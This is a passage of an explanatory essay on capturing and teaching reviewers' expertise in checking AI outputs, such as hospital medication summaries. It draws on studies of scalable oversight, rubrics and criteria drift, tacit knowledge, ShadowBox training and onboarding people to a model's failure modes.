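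| Correct: uses a newer kidney result than the admission note | 3, 1 | 8, 9 | 6, 2 |
| Correct: includes a drug started after admission | 1, 3 | 9, 8 | 3, 7 |
| **Variation between cases** | 12 | 16.3 | 0.67 |
| **Variation on repeated cases** | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| **Ratio** | 6 | 32.7 | 0.08 |

Variation here means statistical variance, although other measures are possible. Reviewer A's average ratings for the four summaries are 8, 8, 2 and 2. Each is 3 away from the overall average of 5, so the squared differences add up to 36. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of summaries, gives a variance of 12. Her two ratings of any one summary are each 1 away from their average, which gives a variance of 2. The ratio is 12 divided by 2, or 6.

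Reviewer C deserves his low ratio, because his ratings change so much from one occasion to the next that we can learn almost nothing about the summaries from them. But Reviewer B has by far the highest ratio and is wrong about all four summaries. He compares each summary with the admission note and distrusts any difference, a bad rule that he applies very consistently. The two dangerous summaries match the note because the tool copied outdated information from it, and the two good ones differ because the tool used newer records.

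This weakness follows from the ratio's design. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) call the ratio a coherence criterion, meaning that it measures whether someone's judgements fit together, not whether they are true. The original paper likewise offers only a "partial definition" of expertise. A low ratio is a good reason not to copy a reviewer, but a high one justifies copying her only if there is other evidence that she is right.

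Studies of the ratio have had mixed results. In realistic simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher ratios tended to make fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and pilots' ratios were unrelated to their flight experience. Flying more may not improve this kind of judgement, or the ratio may not detect the improvement. It is hard to tell which without known answers, so a hospital that can plant errors in its summaries should rely mainly on reviewers' measured success.

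### Learning from the most successful judges

Scalable oversight is research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can check AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is to find the people who judge AI answers best, record what they do and train models to do the same. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Confirmation bias*, as part of two experiments on whether simple kinds of help make people better judges. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

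Earlier work had made the idea look promising. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But participants could also have done well by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else, in which case the practices they reported did not cause their success.

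In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants gave their own answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and they received written guidelines based on the strategies from Bowman's study. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

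Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the discussion. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, although it seemed to help when the model was wrong. The guidelines did not make people good judges, but because everyone received them, the experiment cannot show whether they helped a little.

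The researchers then looked at the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong and the participant was right. In 20 of these, the model simply supported the correct answer during the chat. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. The other 12 included slips, guesses and one person who looked outside the chat. Many of the 72 successes therefore did not come from good questioning, so a trainer can't infer good questioning from a correct answer alone.

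To see whether a good strategy would transfer, Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one conversation at a time from each participant and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. It normally got 75% of these right. The largest improvement was just under ten percentage points, to 84.9%, using one person's conversations. That person's conversations were unusually long, and the researchers suspect that the extra steps gave the model more chance to correct itself. The result was probably also partly luck, since it was the best of 192 attempts.

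The second experiment gave people more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. This group got 73% right and the others 74%, which is not a significant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

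After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even though later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people confirmed one of the AI's claims, they may have become more confident in its conclusion. A pharmacist could make the same mistake if she checked nineteen lines of a summary, found them correct, and then trusted the twentieth without checking it.

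Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they averaged 73%. Two of them got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while another got only half right. If all ten had had a 73% chance on each question, the chance of two scores of 42 or more would have been less than 1%, so these two probably had some relevant skill.

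The researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two people had researched their questions. They then had it write similar records for 362 new questions and used these to help it answer. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly. But the model wrote the records without searching for anything, so it copied how the two people worked without the evidence they found. A separate system that did check facts through web searches brought no improvement either.

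These failures are evidence against the easy version of the proposal, in which a model picks up good judges' skill by reading a few records of their work. They are weaker evidence about teaching people, who can search for themselves and ask the expert what she was looking for. The two top scorers had also never seen an AI answer, so they had shown skill at research but not necessarily at resisting a persuasive wrong answer. For AI review, a hospital should choose people who succeed while looking at the tool's output, and check that they do better than a reviewer who approves everything.

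Even a proven reviewer will have some habits that contribute nothing. Recchia and colleagues usefully selected the two lowest scorers for closer study as well as the two highest. If both pairs search for the same terms, the search terms are unlikely to explain the difference in their scores.

### When good reviewers disagree

Suppose two pharmacists both do well on the planted errors. When one finds an outdated kidney figure, she rejects the whole summary. The other corrects the dose and approves the rest. The trainer can partly settle which practice to copy by counting how many past summaries with one outdated figure also contained a second error. If a third of them did, rejecting the summary is sensible, but if only one in 200 did, correcting the dose is probably enough.

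Two experts who respond differently to an outdated figure in an AI output may both be right about their own patients. In intensive care, several results can change overnight, so one outdated figure is a strong reason to doubt the others. On a ward where patients are stable, it may be an isolated error. If both experts are right, a new reviewer needs to learn when each practice applies, and a compromise might suit neither setting.

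Other disagreements are about what matters most. A pharmacist who rejects anything doubtful catches more errors but also delays more medicines. Similarly, some of the graders wanted to protect students from unfair fails, while others wanted to remove undeserved points. Testing can measure the harm each policy causes, but the people responsible for the service have to decide which harm is acceptable. The trainer should not silently make that decision by choosing whose habits to teach.

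Good reviewers may also catch different errors. If two pharmacists each catch six of ten planted errors but only three are the same, together they catch nine. Teaching only one pharmacist's method would miss some of the errors the other catches. Combining their methods may also produce more false alarms, so the trainer should test the combined method before teaching it.

When there is no evidence to settle a disagreement, a vote can mislead, because three pharmacists who learned from the same supervisor may share a blind spot. Researchers who combine expert judgements still disagree about whether to give more weight to people with better test results or count everyone equally. With only a handful of pharmacists and a few dozen test cases, small differences in score are a weak reason to overrule anyone, and the trainer should record the minority view.

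## Writing the practice down

Once a trainer has chosen which practices to pass on, someone has to write them down for reviewers who cannot sit beside the expert. Many hospitals would probably start with a checklist, which might include the line "verify dose".

Suppose a newcomer applies that line to the summary with the outdated kidney figure. She works out that a full dose is right for that figure and ticks the box. She has followed the checklist, but the patient still gets too much of the drug. The line leaves out that the kidney figure may be older than the latest blood test, that she can check this in the laboratory results, and that a new potassium treatment is a reason for suspicion. It also doesn't cover what to do about the other drugs on the list once she has found one outdated figure.

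She would catch the error if the checklist had a longer line that included checking the latest kidney result, and a few lines like it may be enough for a ward's most common dangerous faults. But a checklist with a line for every possible fault would be too long to follow.

### Five kinds of record

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Steps that people must not forget | The reasons for each step, and signs that a case needs more | People who already know how to do each step |
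| List of questions | What an expert wonders about | The answers and where to find them | Reviewers who know the subject, even with an unfamiliar tool |
| Table of cues and newcomers' errors | Warning signs, what they may mean, and typical mistakes | The order of events and how the expert weighed conflicting evidence | Reviewers with basic subject knowledge, and trainers planning a course |
| Annotated case | The order of events, false starts and reasons | Breadth, since each case covers one or two faults | Newcomers, preferably with someone to ask |
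| Scoring rubric | A shared standard for the finished output | How to find the fault | Graders, testers and, with caution, language models |

*An embodied cognition based model of medical experts’ tacit knowledge* proposes that tacit knowledge in medicine has four parts: the expert, the context, the thinking and the action. A checklist mostly covers the action, while an annotated case can also cover the context and the thinking, so it takes longer to read.

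Questions carry over to new faults better than instructions do. For example, asking "How old is the information behind this dose?" would help with both a missed blood test and a drug that a doctor stopped yesterday. But a newcomer may not know which screen has the answer.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics replaced overall impressions of a language model's answers with explicit criteria, which makes scores easier to compare and repeat. Developers now also use rubrics to train models. In the pharmacy, a rubric would let two reviewers see where they disagree about a summary. But the total score could hide a serious error, because a summary with 19 correct lines and one dangerous dose would score 95%. A summary therefore has to fail outright if it misses any of certain critical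 criteria.

### The pharmacist's case on paper

A trainer could turn the interview with the pharmacist into a single row of a cues table:

| Cue | What it may mean | What to check | Newcomers' common error | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new potassium-lowering treatment beside a normal kidney figure | The kidneys have got worse since the figure was taken | The latest kidney result, then the dose of every drug that the kidneys clear | Comparing the figure with the admission note, where the tool found it | High potassium has other causes, and some patients with failing kidneys are not on this treatment |

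The same interview also fills a one-page annotated case. The dates and version number are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Stage | What happened | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | The patient is 81. The summary gives a normal kidney figure and the full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. | The dose is right for the figure, but the summary does not show the figure's date. |
| First reading | The pharmacist accepts the kidney line and reads on. | An experienced reviewer nearly approved this summary. |
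| The cue | Several lines later, she notices that a doctor started a potassium-lowering treatment yesterday. | Failing kidneys often raise potassium, so the treatment does not fit a normal kidney figure. |
| The search | She opens the laboratory results and sorts them by date. | The doctor must have seen a potassium result, and laboratories usually report kidney function from the same sample. |
| The conflict | A blood test from two days after admission shows much worse kidneys. | She believes the test because it is newer and the nurses recorded less urine. The admission note is no extra support for the summary, because the tool copied the figure from it. |
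| The decision | She rejects the whole summary. | A tool that missed one late result may have missed others. A dated kidney result from the past day would have satisfied her. |
| The near miss | Without the potassium treatment, she would probably have approved the summary. | Check the latest kidney result for these drugs even when nothing looks odd. |
| Disagreement | A colleague would correct the dose and approve the rest. | Nobody has yet counted how often summaries with one outdated figure contain a second error. |
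| About this entry | Written on 4 May 2026 from an interview and the screen log. Tool version 3.2. | Review by 4 November 2026, or at the next update if that comes first. |

A reviewer can read the row in a few seconds, and thirty such rows would fit in a short booklet. But she would have to read the case to learn that the expert accepted the figure at first, and why the expert expected to find a newer result.

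A newcomer might also learn the wrong lesson from a single case, and start looking for elderly patients on potassium treatments when the underlying problem is old information. The trainer could add a case in which the patient had the treatment but the kidney figure was up to date, and another in which the kidneys had failed but there was no treatment to hint at it. All three could serve as exercises with the comments hidden.

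### Whether expertise survives being written down

In the early 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied people who built *expert systems*, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to new cases. The builders interviewed specialists and turned their answers into code. Forsythe found that the builders treated knowledge as something to extract from an expert, and so lost its social and practical side. They also left things out when they described their own jobs. She connected both kinds of omission with a well-known weakness of expert systems, which could work well on familiar problems but fail abruptly on slightly different ones. She thought the builders' unspoken assumptions were partly to blame for these failures, which the builders saw as a purely technical problem.

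The idea of extraction lasted longer than those systems. *Biomedical Knowledge Integration*, a textbook chapter from 2012, still defines knowledge acquisition as extracting knowledge from experts, literature and databases for a computer to use, although it also includes checking the resulting system.

Forsythe's criticism also applies to the pharmacist's case. The instruction "She rejects the whole summary" is incomplete. Rejecting it works only because someone on the ward then prepares a correct list before the next medicine round. The pharmacist may know which nurse to phone and which doctor will want to hear about the kidneys first. A trainer who asks only about her reasoning will probably never learn this.

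In a course paper, *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers who built expert systems. Citing Davis and colleagues, Roy points out that any way of representing knowledge involves commitments about what exists and how to reason about it, and so biases what people record. If he is right, even a trainer with an anthropologist's sensitivity would lose something by filling in a table. The cues table above has no column for whom to phone, so people who fill it in probably won't mention the nurse, though a column is easy to add once someone notices the gap.

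The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps show how far the criticism reaches. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, because they have never had to or don't realise that the other person lacks it. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire and keep it by taking part in that community's life. The third kind is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, and matters little for reading summaries.

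The pharmacist had left the potassium cue unspoken but could explain it as soon as someone asked the right question. The meaning of a "recent" kidney result is closer to collective knowledge. It may mean this morning in intensive care and this week on a ward with stable patients. Staff adjust the meaning as treatments and patients change, usually without saying so. A trainer can write "within the past day", but a newcomer will still have to learn from colleagues when to make exceptions.

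For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) studied radiologists and their AI tools over 18 months through observation and interviews. To decide whether a visible anomaly was a disease, the radiologists needed information about the patient's circumstances that the tools did not process. Anichini and colleagues also argue that ways of reading an image may belong to a particular hospital or department rather than to the whole profession. A record from one hospital may therefore need changes before another can use it, even if both have the same tool.

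Researchers who use cognitive task analysis can accept much of this and still argue that a partial record may improve training. In the study of emergency airway surgery, for example, the interviews missed some steps but produced many more than the experts' own descriptions did. Newcomers never have a complete record to learn from, so a partial one should be compared with whatever they would otherwise use.

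This reply is convincing for knowledge that is merely unspoken. It is weaker for collective knowledge, because a newcomer who has only the booklet might apply "within the past day" too rigidly and reject good summaries. It would be safer to discuss the record with an experienced colleague than to use it as a substitute for one. Some builders of expert systems came to a similar view and began to describe their work as building a model with the expert instead of transferring knowledge from her.

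### Criteria that change as people grade

Forsythe and Collins were concerned with what a record leaves out. But even a good record can stop matching its writers' judgements, sometimes within an hour.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners assess a language model's output. Most had the model pick out named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the practitioners could edit. They then marked individual outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen searched for automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

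The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Some people wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output. Some also reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

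For a trainer, these two changes are very different. Adding a criterion for an unexpected fault is usually an improvement, because nobody can list every fault in advance. Relaxing a criterion because the model keeps breaking it may be sensible if the original was too strict, but it may also mean people have got used to bad work. If a summary tool never shows the date of a kidney result, pharmacists may stop treating a missing date as a fault, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

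Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. They compare the developers to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they find common errors, and to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. They add that changing the model or its instructions can make the criteria drift further. The comparisons are reasonable, but the study is weak evidence about pharmacists who have judged the same kind of document for years, because its nine developers were working on a new task in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes, and few had time for a second round.

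Later work suggests that some apparent changes in standards are just inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weren't told that one idea would appear in both sessions. Their overall ratings of it rose by an average of 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

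Individual ratings were much less steady than the average. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed. But the weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like people applying the same priorities unevenly than a steady drift in what they value. The study could not have detected new criteria, because the researchers rated every idea on the same eight dimensions. Still, a trainer who sees one pharmacist change her mind about a summary should ask her to grade a few other summaries twice before rewriting anything.

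People may also misread sound criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers often confused or merged criteria, and sometimes gave a good score alongside a negative comment. Over the first two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. Practice with a rubric therefore doesn't guarantee that people will apply it as intended.

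Experts can improve criteria when they have real outputs in front of them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The developers first drafted criteria from online advice about good practice, but realised that these were too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with the scores a language model had given those answers. Where the experts disagreed with a score, they tried to clarify the wording of the criteria, adjust the scale or add guidance about context.

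The experts made only minor edits, partly because they could not immediately see how a new wording would change the scores. A hospital that wants more substantial edits could let its experts test each revision on old summaries during the meeting.

### Keeping the record honest

Criteria and cases work best together, because each helps correct the other. A criterion such as "every dose fits the patient's current kidney function" is short enough to apply to every summary, and the annotated case shows what "current" meant on one particular morning. If reviewers later interpret the criterion differently, they can check whether the summary in the case would still fail. If it would now pass, they have either relaxed the standard or found a reason to change it, and they should write down which.

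*RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics with language models, includes a useful test for proposed revisions. The system grades the same answer with the old and new criteria. A different verdict is not enough to pass the test, so a reviewing model also checks that the new criteria fail the answer because of the fault that prompted the change, and that they do not exclude valid answers or drop other sound requirements.

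People could do the same in the pharmacy. Suppose someone proposes rejecting every summary without a kidney result from the past day. This would catch the outdated figure, but testing the rule on twenty good summaries would show that it also rejects those for stable patients whose drugs aren't cleared by the kidneys. Limiting the rule to drugs that the kidneys clear would remove many of those false alarms. If a language model will apply the criteria, someone also has to check that it responds to the new wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for health conversations, and the model reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

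The record should also include disagreements, with each side's reasons and the evidence that would settle them. If the pharmacist's case left out her colleague's view, a newcomer on the colleague's ward would think he was breaking a rule, and nobody would remember to count the second errors. A reviewer may also have a good reason to withdraw her first judgement. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts testing a system that answers questions about research papers sometimes reconsidered a verdict because they thought their own wording had caused the odd answer. Without a note of the reason, such a change would look like carelessness.

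Each entry needs a date and the version of the tool it describes, since warnings about the tool can go out of date long before medical ones. Keeping the two kinds of warning on separate lines lets a trainer delete one about the tool without losing the medical one. Suppliers may change a model without changing the name on the screen, so the hospital should ask to be told about updates and set a review date in case it isn't told. At the review, someone can run the old cases through the current tool and remove warnings about faults that no longer occur.

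*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for AI-assisted text analysis, in which only people can change the knowledge and criteria that the AI system uses. Every change creates a new version that records who made it or why, and every result includes the number of the version used to produce it. The AI can suggest a new category, but a person has to accept, modify or reject it. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested how this affects anyone's work, and it could be more paperwork than a small pharmacy can manage. But even a simple version history would be useful. If a wrong dose got through in March, the hospital could look up what its guidance said at the time before blaming the pharmacist who had followed it.

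## Teaching the practice to new reviewers

A new pharmacist could read a booklet of cues and annotated cases in an evening, but spotting one wrong line in forty summaries on the ward also takes practice.

### Cognitive apprenticeship

Someone who watches a pharmacist check summaries mostly sees her scroll, whereas an apprentice tailor can learn a good deal by watching a master cut cloth. The education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed *cognitive apprenticeship*, which adapts craft training to skills that consist largely of thinking. They wrote about reading, writing and mathematics, but a hospital could use their six teaching methods to teach AI review.

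In *modelling*, the expert does the task while thinking aloud. The pharmacist would review a batch of summaries this way in front of the newcomer, without knowing beforehand which contain errors. Otherwise she would probably go straight to the error, and he would never hear her accept the kidney figure, read on and then go back to it.

In *coaching*, the newcomer reviews while the expert watches and gives hints. If he reads past the kidney line, she could wait until he reaches the potassium treatment and then ask why a patient might need it. Telling him immediately that the dose is wrong would fix this summary but wouldn't teach him to make the connection himself.

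*Scaffolding* is temporary help that the teacher gradually withdraws. The pharmacist might begin by telling a newcomer that one of five marked lines is wrong, later say only that the summary contains an error, and finally say nothing. By then most of the practice summaries should be correct, as they are on the ward. A newcomer who has practised on batches where half the summaries are wrong may reject far too many summaries on the ward.

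In *articulation*, the learner puts his reasoning into words. The pharmacist should ask him to explain his approvals as well as his rejections, since a lucky approval looks the same as a careful one. In *reflection*, he compares his method with hers, perhaps by watching recordings of both their screens. He might notice that both opened the laboratory results but only she sorted them by date.

The last method is *exploration*, in which learners set their own problems. A learner could make up a patient whose doctor stops a drug after admission, run the record through a test copy of the tool, and check whether the drug still appears in the output. The learner might find a fault the teacher has never seen.

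All this takes a lot of the pharmacist's time, and a hospital may have only one or two people like her. Experts also aren't always good teachers. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes this shortage of experts as a bottleneck and evaluates a way around it.

### How ShadowBox works

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. He developed the method for a master's thesis in 2008, and Gary Klein later worked with him to refine it. A *ShadowBox* exercise goes like this:

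1. The trainee reads a realistic scenario, sometimes with maps or pictures.
2. The story stops at a decision point, where she ranks several options, usually three to six. The question may be what to do, which goal comes first, which cue to watch or what information to look for.
3. She writes down her reasons. The name ShadowBox comes from the small box she writes them in, which forces her to choose what matters most.
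4. She sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options, with a summary of their reasons. If they disagreed, she may also see the minority view.
5. She writes down what the experts noticed and she missed. The story then continues to the next decision point.

The experts work through the scenario in advance, so they don't have to attend the training. Trainees enjoy finding out whether their rankings match the experts', but Klein and Borders think they learn mainly by comparing their reasons with the experts'. Like Bloom and Broder's weaker students, trainees have to work out for themselves what better performers do differently.

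Some questions reveal expertise better than others. Child-protection caseworkers tended to follow the official guidelines when they ranked possible actions. Highly skilled caseworkers differed much more from ordinary ones on questions about priorities or cues. An exercise in which reviewers only decide whether to approve a summary might therefore miss much of the pharmacist's skill.

### What the ShadowBox trials measured

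Klein and Borders describe three trials, one run by Hintze with fire officers and two they ran themselves with Marines and soldiers. The scenarios in their own two trials were about gaining civilians' cooperation without antagonising them.

| | Fire officers | Marines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 recently promoted lieutenants | 59 officers and staff sergeants | 30 second lieutenants |
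| Training | Four scenarios in one day | Four scenarios in about three hours, with no discussion | Four scenarios on a tablet, in 47 minutes on average |
| Comparison group | Same scenarios without the experts' answers | Same scenarios without the experts' answers | None |
| Agreement with experts on the last scenario | Average score of 86.9, against 73.6 without the answers | Same top choice 59% of the time, against 44% without the answers | Same top choice 58% of the time, up from 48% on the first scenario |

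The fire officers scored 18% higher than their comparison group, but Hintze did not account for the groups' starting scores. In the Marine trial, the groups did not differ significantly on the first scenario. Klein and Borders put the trained Marines' final advantage over the comparison group at 28%, but the trained group's final score of 59% is about 34% higher than the comparison group's 44%. The 28% figure fits the trained group's own improvement from 46% to 59%.

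Both groups of Marines practised and wrote down their reasons, but only one group saw the experts' answers. In that group, 20 of 29 Marines agreed more with the experts by the end, compared with 14 of 31 in the other group. This suggests that practice and writing alone were not enough. However, all 29 Marines who saw the answers were at Camp Lejeune, while about half of the others were at Camp Pendleton. The researchers found no significant difference between the bases, but with groups this small they could easily have missed one.

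The soldiers improved by 21% in under an hour, though ten of the 30 agreed with the experts less at the end than at the start. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from seeing the experts' answers. The soldiers all did the scenarios in the same order, so the last one may have been easier than the first, but Klein and Borders respond that the two scenarios had produced similar scores when different Marines started with them.

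All three trials measured agreement with experts, not the quality of decisions. The Marines' panel began with eight experts, and the researchers dropped five whose answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach. A Marine could therefore score badly by agreeing with the majority of the original panel. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement relates to job performance. They were also evaluating a method they had helped to develop.

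The trials are reasonable evidence that people can move towards an expert panel's judgement within hours. None of them involved AI outputs, so they don't show that ShadowBox would help anyone catch an AI error.

### A ShadowBox exercise from the pharmacist's case

In this invented exercise, the panel is three pharmacists who have done well at finding planted errors. The trainee first sees the whole summary as it would appear on the ward and clicks on every line she would look into. Klein and Borders describe a similar video format, in which trainees click on cues and compare their clicks with the experts'. The trainee then goes through three decision points and ranks the options at each, which are shown in random order. She has to click before she ranks because she could work out where to look from a question about kidneys.

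| Decision point | Options in the panel's order | The panel's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The summary gives a normal kidney figure, a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, and a potassium-lowering treatment that began yesterday. Which record would you open first? | 1. Laboratory results<br>2. Drug chart<br>3. Admission note | The treatment does not fit the kidney figure, and the potassium result behind it probably came with a newer kidney result. The tool may have copied its figure from the admission note. |
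| A blood test from two days after admission shows much worse kidneys. What matters most in deciding which figure to believe? | 1. The dates of the two figures<br>2. The nurses' record of less urine<br>3. The match between the summary and the admission note | The newer test describes the patient now, and the urine record supports it independently. The match adds nothing if the tool copied the note. |
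| What would you do with the summary? | 1. Reject all of it<br>2. Correct the dose and approve the rest<br>3. Approve it and ask for another blood test | Two pharmacists reject it because the tool may have missed other late results. The third would correct the dose to avoid delaying the other medicines. |

A newcomer might put the admission note first and write, "Check the figure against its source." After reading the panel's reasons, he adds, "I was comparing a copy with the original. They realised there had to be a newer test." This comment is more useful to the trainer than his score because it describes a mistake he could make with any figure in any summary.

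He should also work through a case that has a potassium treatment but an up-to-date kidney figure. A trainee who has only learned to distrust potassium treatments will wrongly reject it.

The pharmacy trainer has an advantage over the military one because she can plant the error, so she knows whether a dose is wrong whatever the panel thinks. If all three experts approve a dangerous summary, a trainee who rejects it is right and should not lose marks for disagreeing with them. The trainer should therefore score decisions against the facts where she can, and score by agreement with the panel only on questions about priorities and methods.

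Several exercises might also teach a broader view of the task. Klein and Borders mention nursing students who saw their job as "getting pills into patients", while highly skilled nurses tried to understand why a patient was resisting. They speculate that a broad outlook like the skilled nurses' helps people organise many smaller skills. A newcomer who treats a summary as a document to proofread will look for lines that seem wrong. One who treats it as a picture of the records at an earlier time has a reason to ask what may have changed since, such as new blood tests or stopped drugs.

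### Teaching where a model fails

Training can also start from the tool's mistakes. General instruction about a tool does this only loosely. For example, Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Radiology*, wrote a primer for radiologists that covers how AI results are produced and why a result may be missing when the radiologist needs it. In this context, computer scientists use *onboarding* to mean practice, before people start using a tool, on cases that show where it does well and badly.

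Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assume that someone who meets a new case remembers similar cases from training and does what was right there. If nothing similar comes to mind, she falls back on her old habit. Their algorithm builds the lesson one example at a time, each time adding the example that would prevent the most errors if she learned from it.

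MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* describes a test of this training using questions about written passages. Trainees either answered a question themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing the AI's answer first. They then learned who had been right, saw contrasting examples and wrote a rule for themselves, such as that the AI was bad at questions about flowers. About half of the trainees wrote accurate rules, and they later got 63% of questions right, compared with 54% for trainees with inaccurate rules. Untrained people who could see the AI's answers got 57%.

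People who write accurate rules may be more careful readers to begin with, so the gap between 63% and 54% does not show how much an accurate rule helps. As a group, the trainees did about as well as the untrained people. Even trainees with accurate rules did not always follow them, so a reviewer may know where a tool fails and still accept its answer there.

Since half of the trainees had drawn the wrong lesson, the next version supplied the rules. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. Their algorithm looks for groups of similar cases where people should change that choice, and estimates the benefit:

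**gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they follow the rule**

In an invented pharmacy example, a tool recommends doses of kidney-cleared drugs for 100 patients who have been in hospital for more than two days. Newcomers accept every dose, and 20 are wrong. If they worked out the doses from the patients' records instead, they would get five wrong, so a rule to ignore the tool for these patients would reduce errors by 15. For skin creams, the tool might make one error in 100 and newcomers three, so the same rule would add two errors.

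The algorithm also limits how small or large a group can be, and looks for groups where the same advice suits most cases. A language model then describes each group in words. It writes a draft, receives cases that the draft wrongly includes or leaves out, and tries again. In one example, the model gradually revised "the highway during the night" to describe an uncongested highway at night, because the first draft had missed that there were no cars.

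In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. Everyone first read a short card about the AI's accuracy, which was 90% for images with more than five traffic lights but 62% for those with one to four. Some then had lessons on ten groups of images. In each lesson they judged an image, found out whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule for that group.

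People who had the AI's help but no lessons were right 77.2% of the time. Those who also had the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, a statistically significant difference (corrected p = 0.042), and they did better than the AI alone, which was right 79% of the time. They also relied on the AI more often, choosing its answer for about 26% of images instead of 17%, which suggests that teaching people where a model fails can also teach them where to trust it.

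The rules may not explain all of the improvement. Another group read no rules, practised with feedback on images that a different algorithm had chosen, and reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than no lessons, but the experiment also did not show that it was worse than the full lessons.

The lessons did not improve accuracy in a second experiment, where people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. Accuracy was 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often already signalled uncertainty, and that the model was so much better than people at this task that the lessons had little to add. People who had no lessons but saw the rules as recommendations beside each question did somewhat worse, at 69.8%, but the difference was not significant after correction.

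The larger limitation for AI review is that these lessons only advise people to use the AI's answer or ignore it. Mozannar and colleagues left working with the AI's answer to reach a better one for later research, but most of the pharmacist's skill is in doing that. A newcomer who learns to distrust doses for long-stay patients still has to know which blood test to check and what to do if it contradicts the summary.

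### Practice designed with child-protection workers

In Allegheny County, some of the researchers who had watched the hotline workers began designing training with them. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes their approach, in which designers first decide what people should be able to do after the training, then choose how to measure it, and only then design the activities. Designers who started with the activities might produce an attractive explanation of the risk score without asking whether workers needed it.

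The researchers sketched two activities. In one, workers would decide past cases with the score in front of them and get immediate feedback. In the other, they would guess the score and see how close they came. Some Allegheny workers had already invented a similar guessing game, so the second activity passes on something that experienced people do. It would teach workers what the model is likely to predict, but not whether to follow the prediction.

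The feedback in the other activity is harder to get right. If the computer marks workers against the outcome the model predicts, they learn to act like the model, even though their job is to judge whether a child is in danger now. The researchers wanted workers to help choose a better measure. They did not plan to introduce the training in Allegheny, and the 2022 paper reports work in progress. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) later tested this kind of practice in a randomised online experiment.

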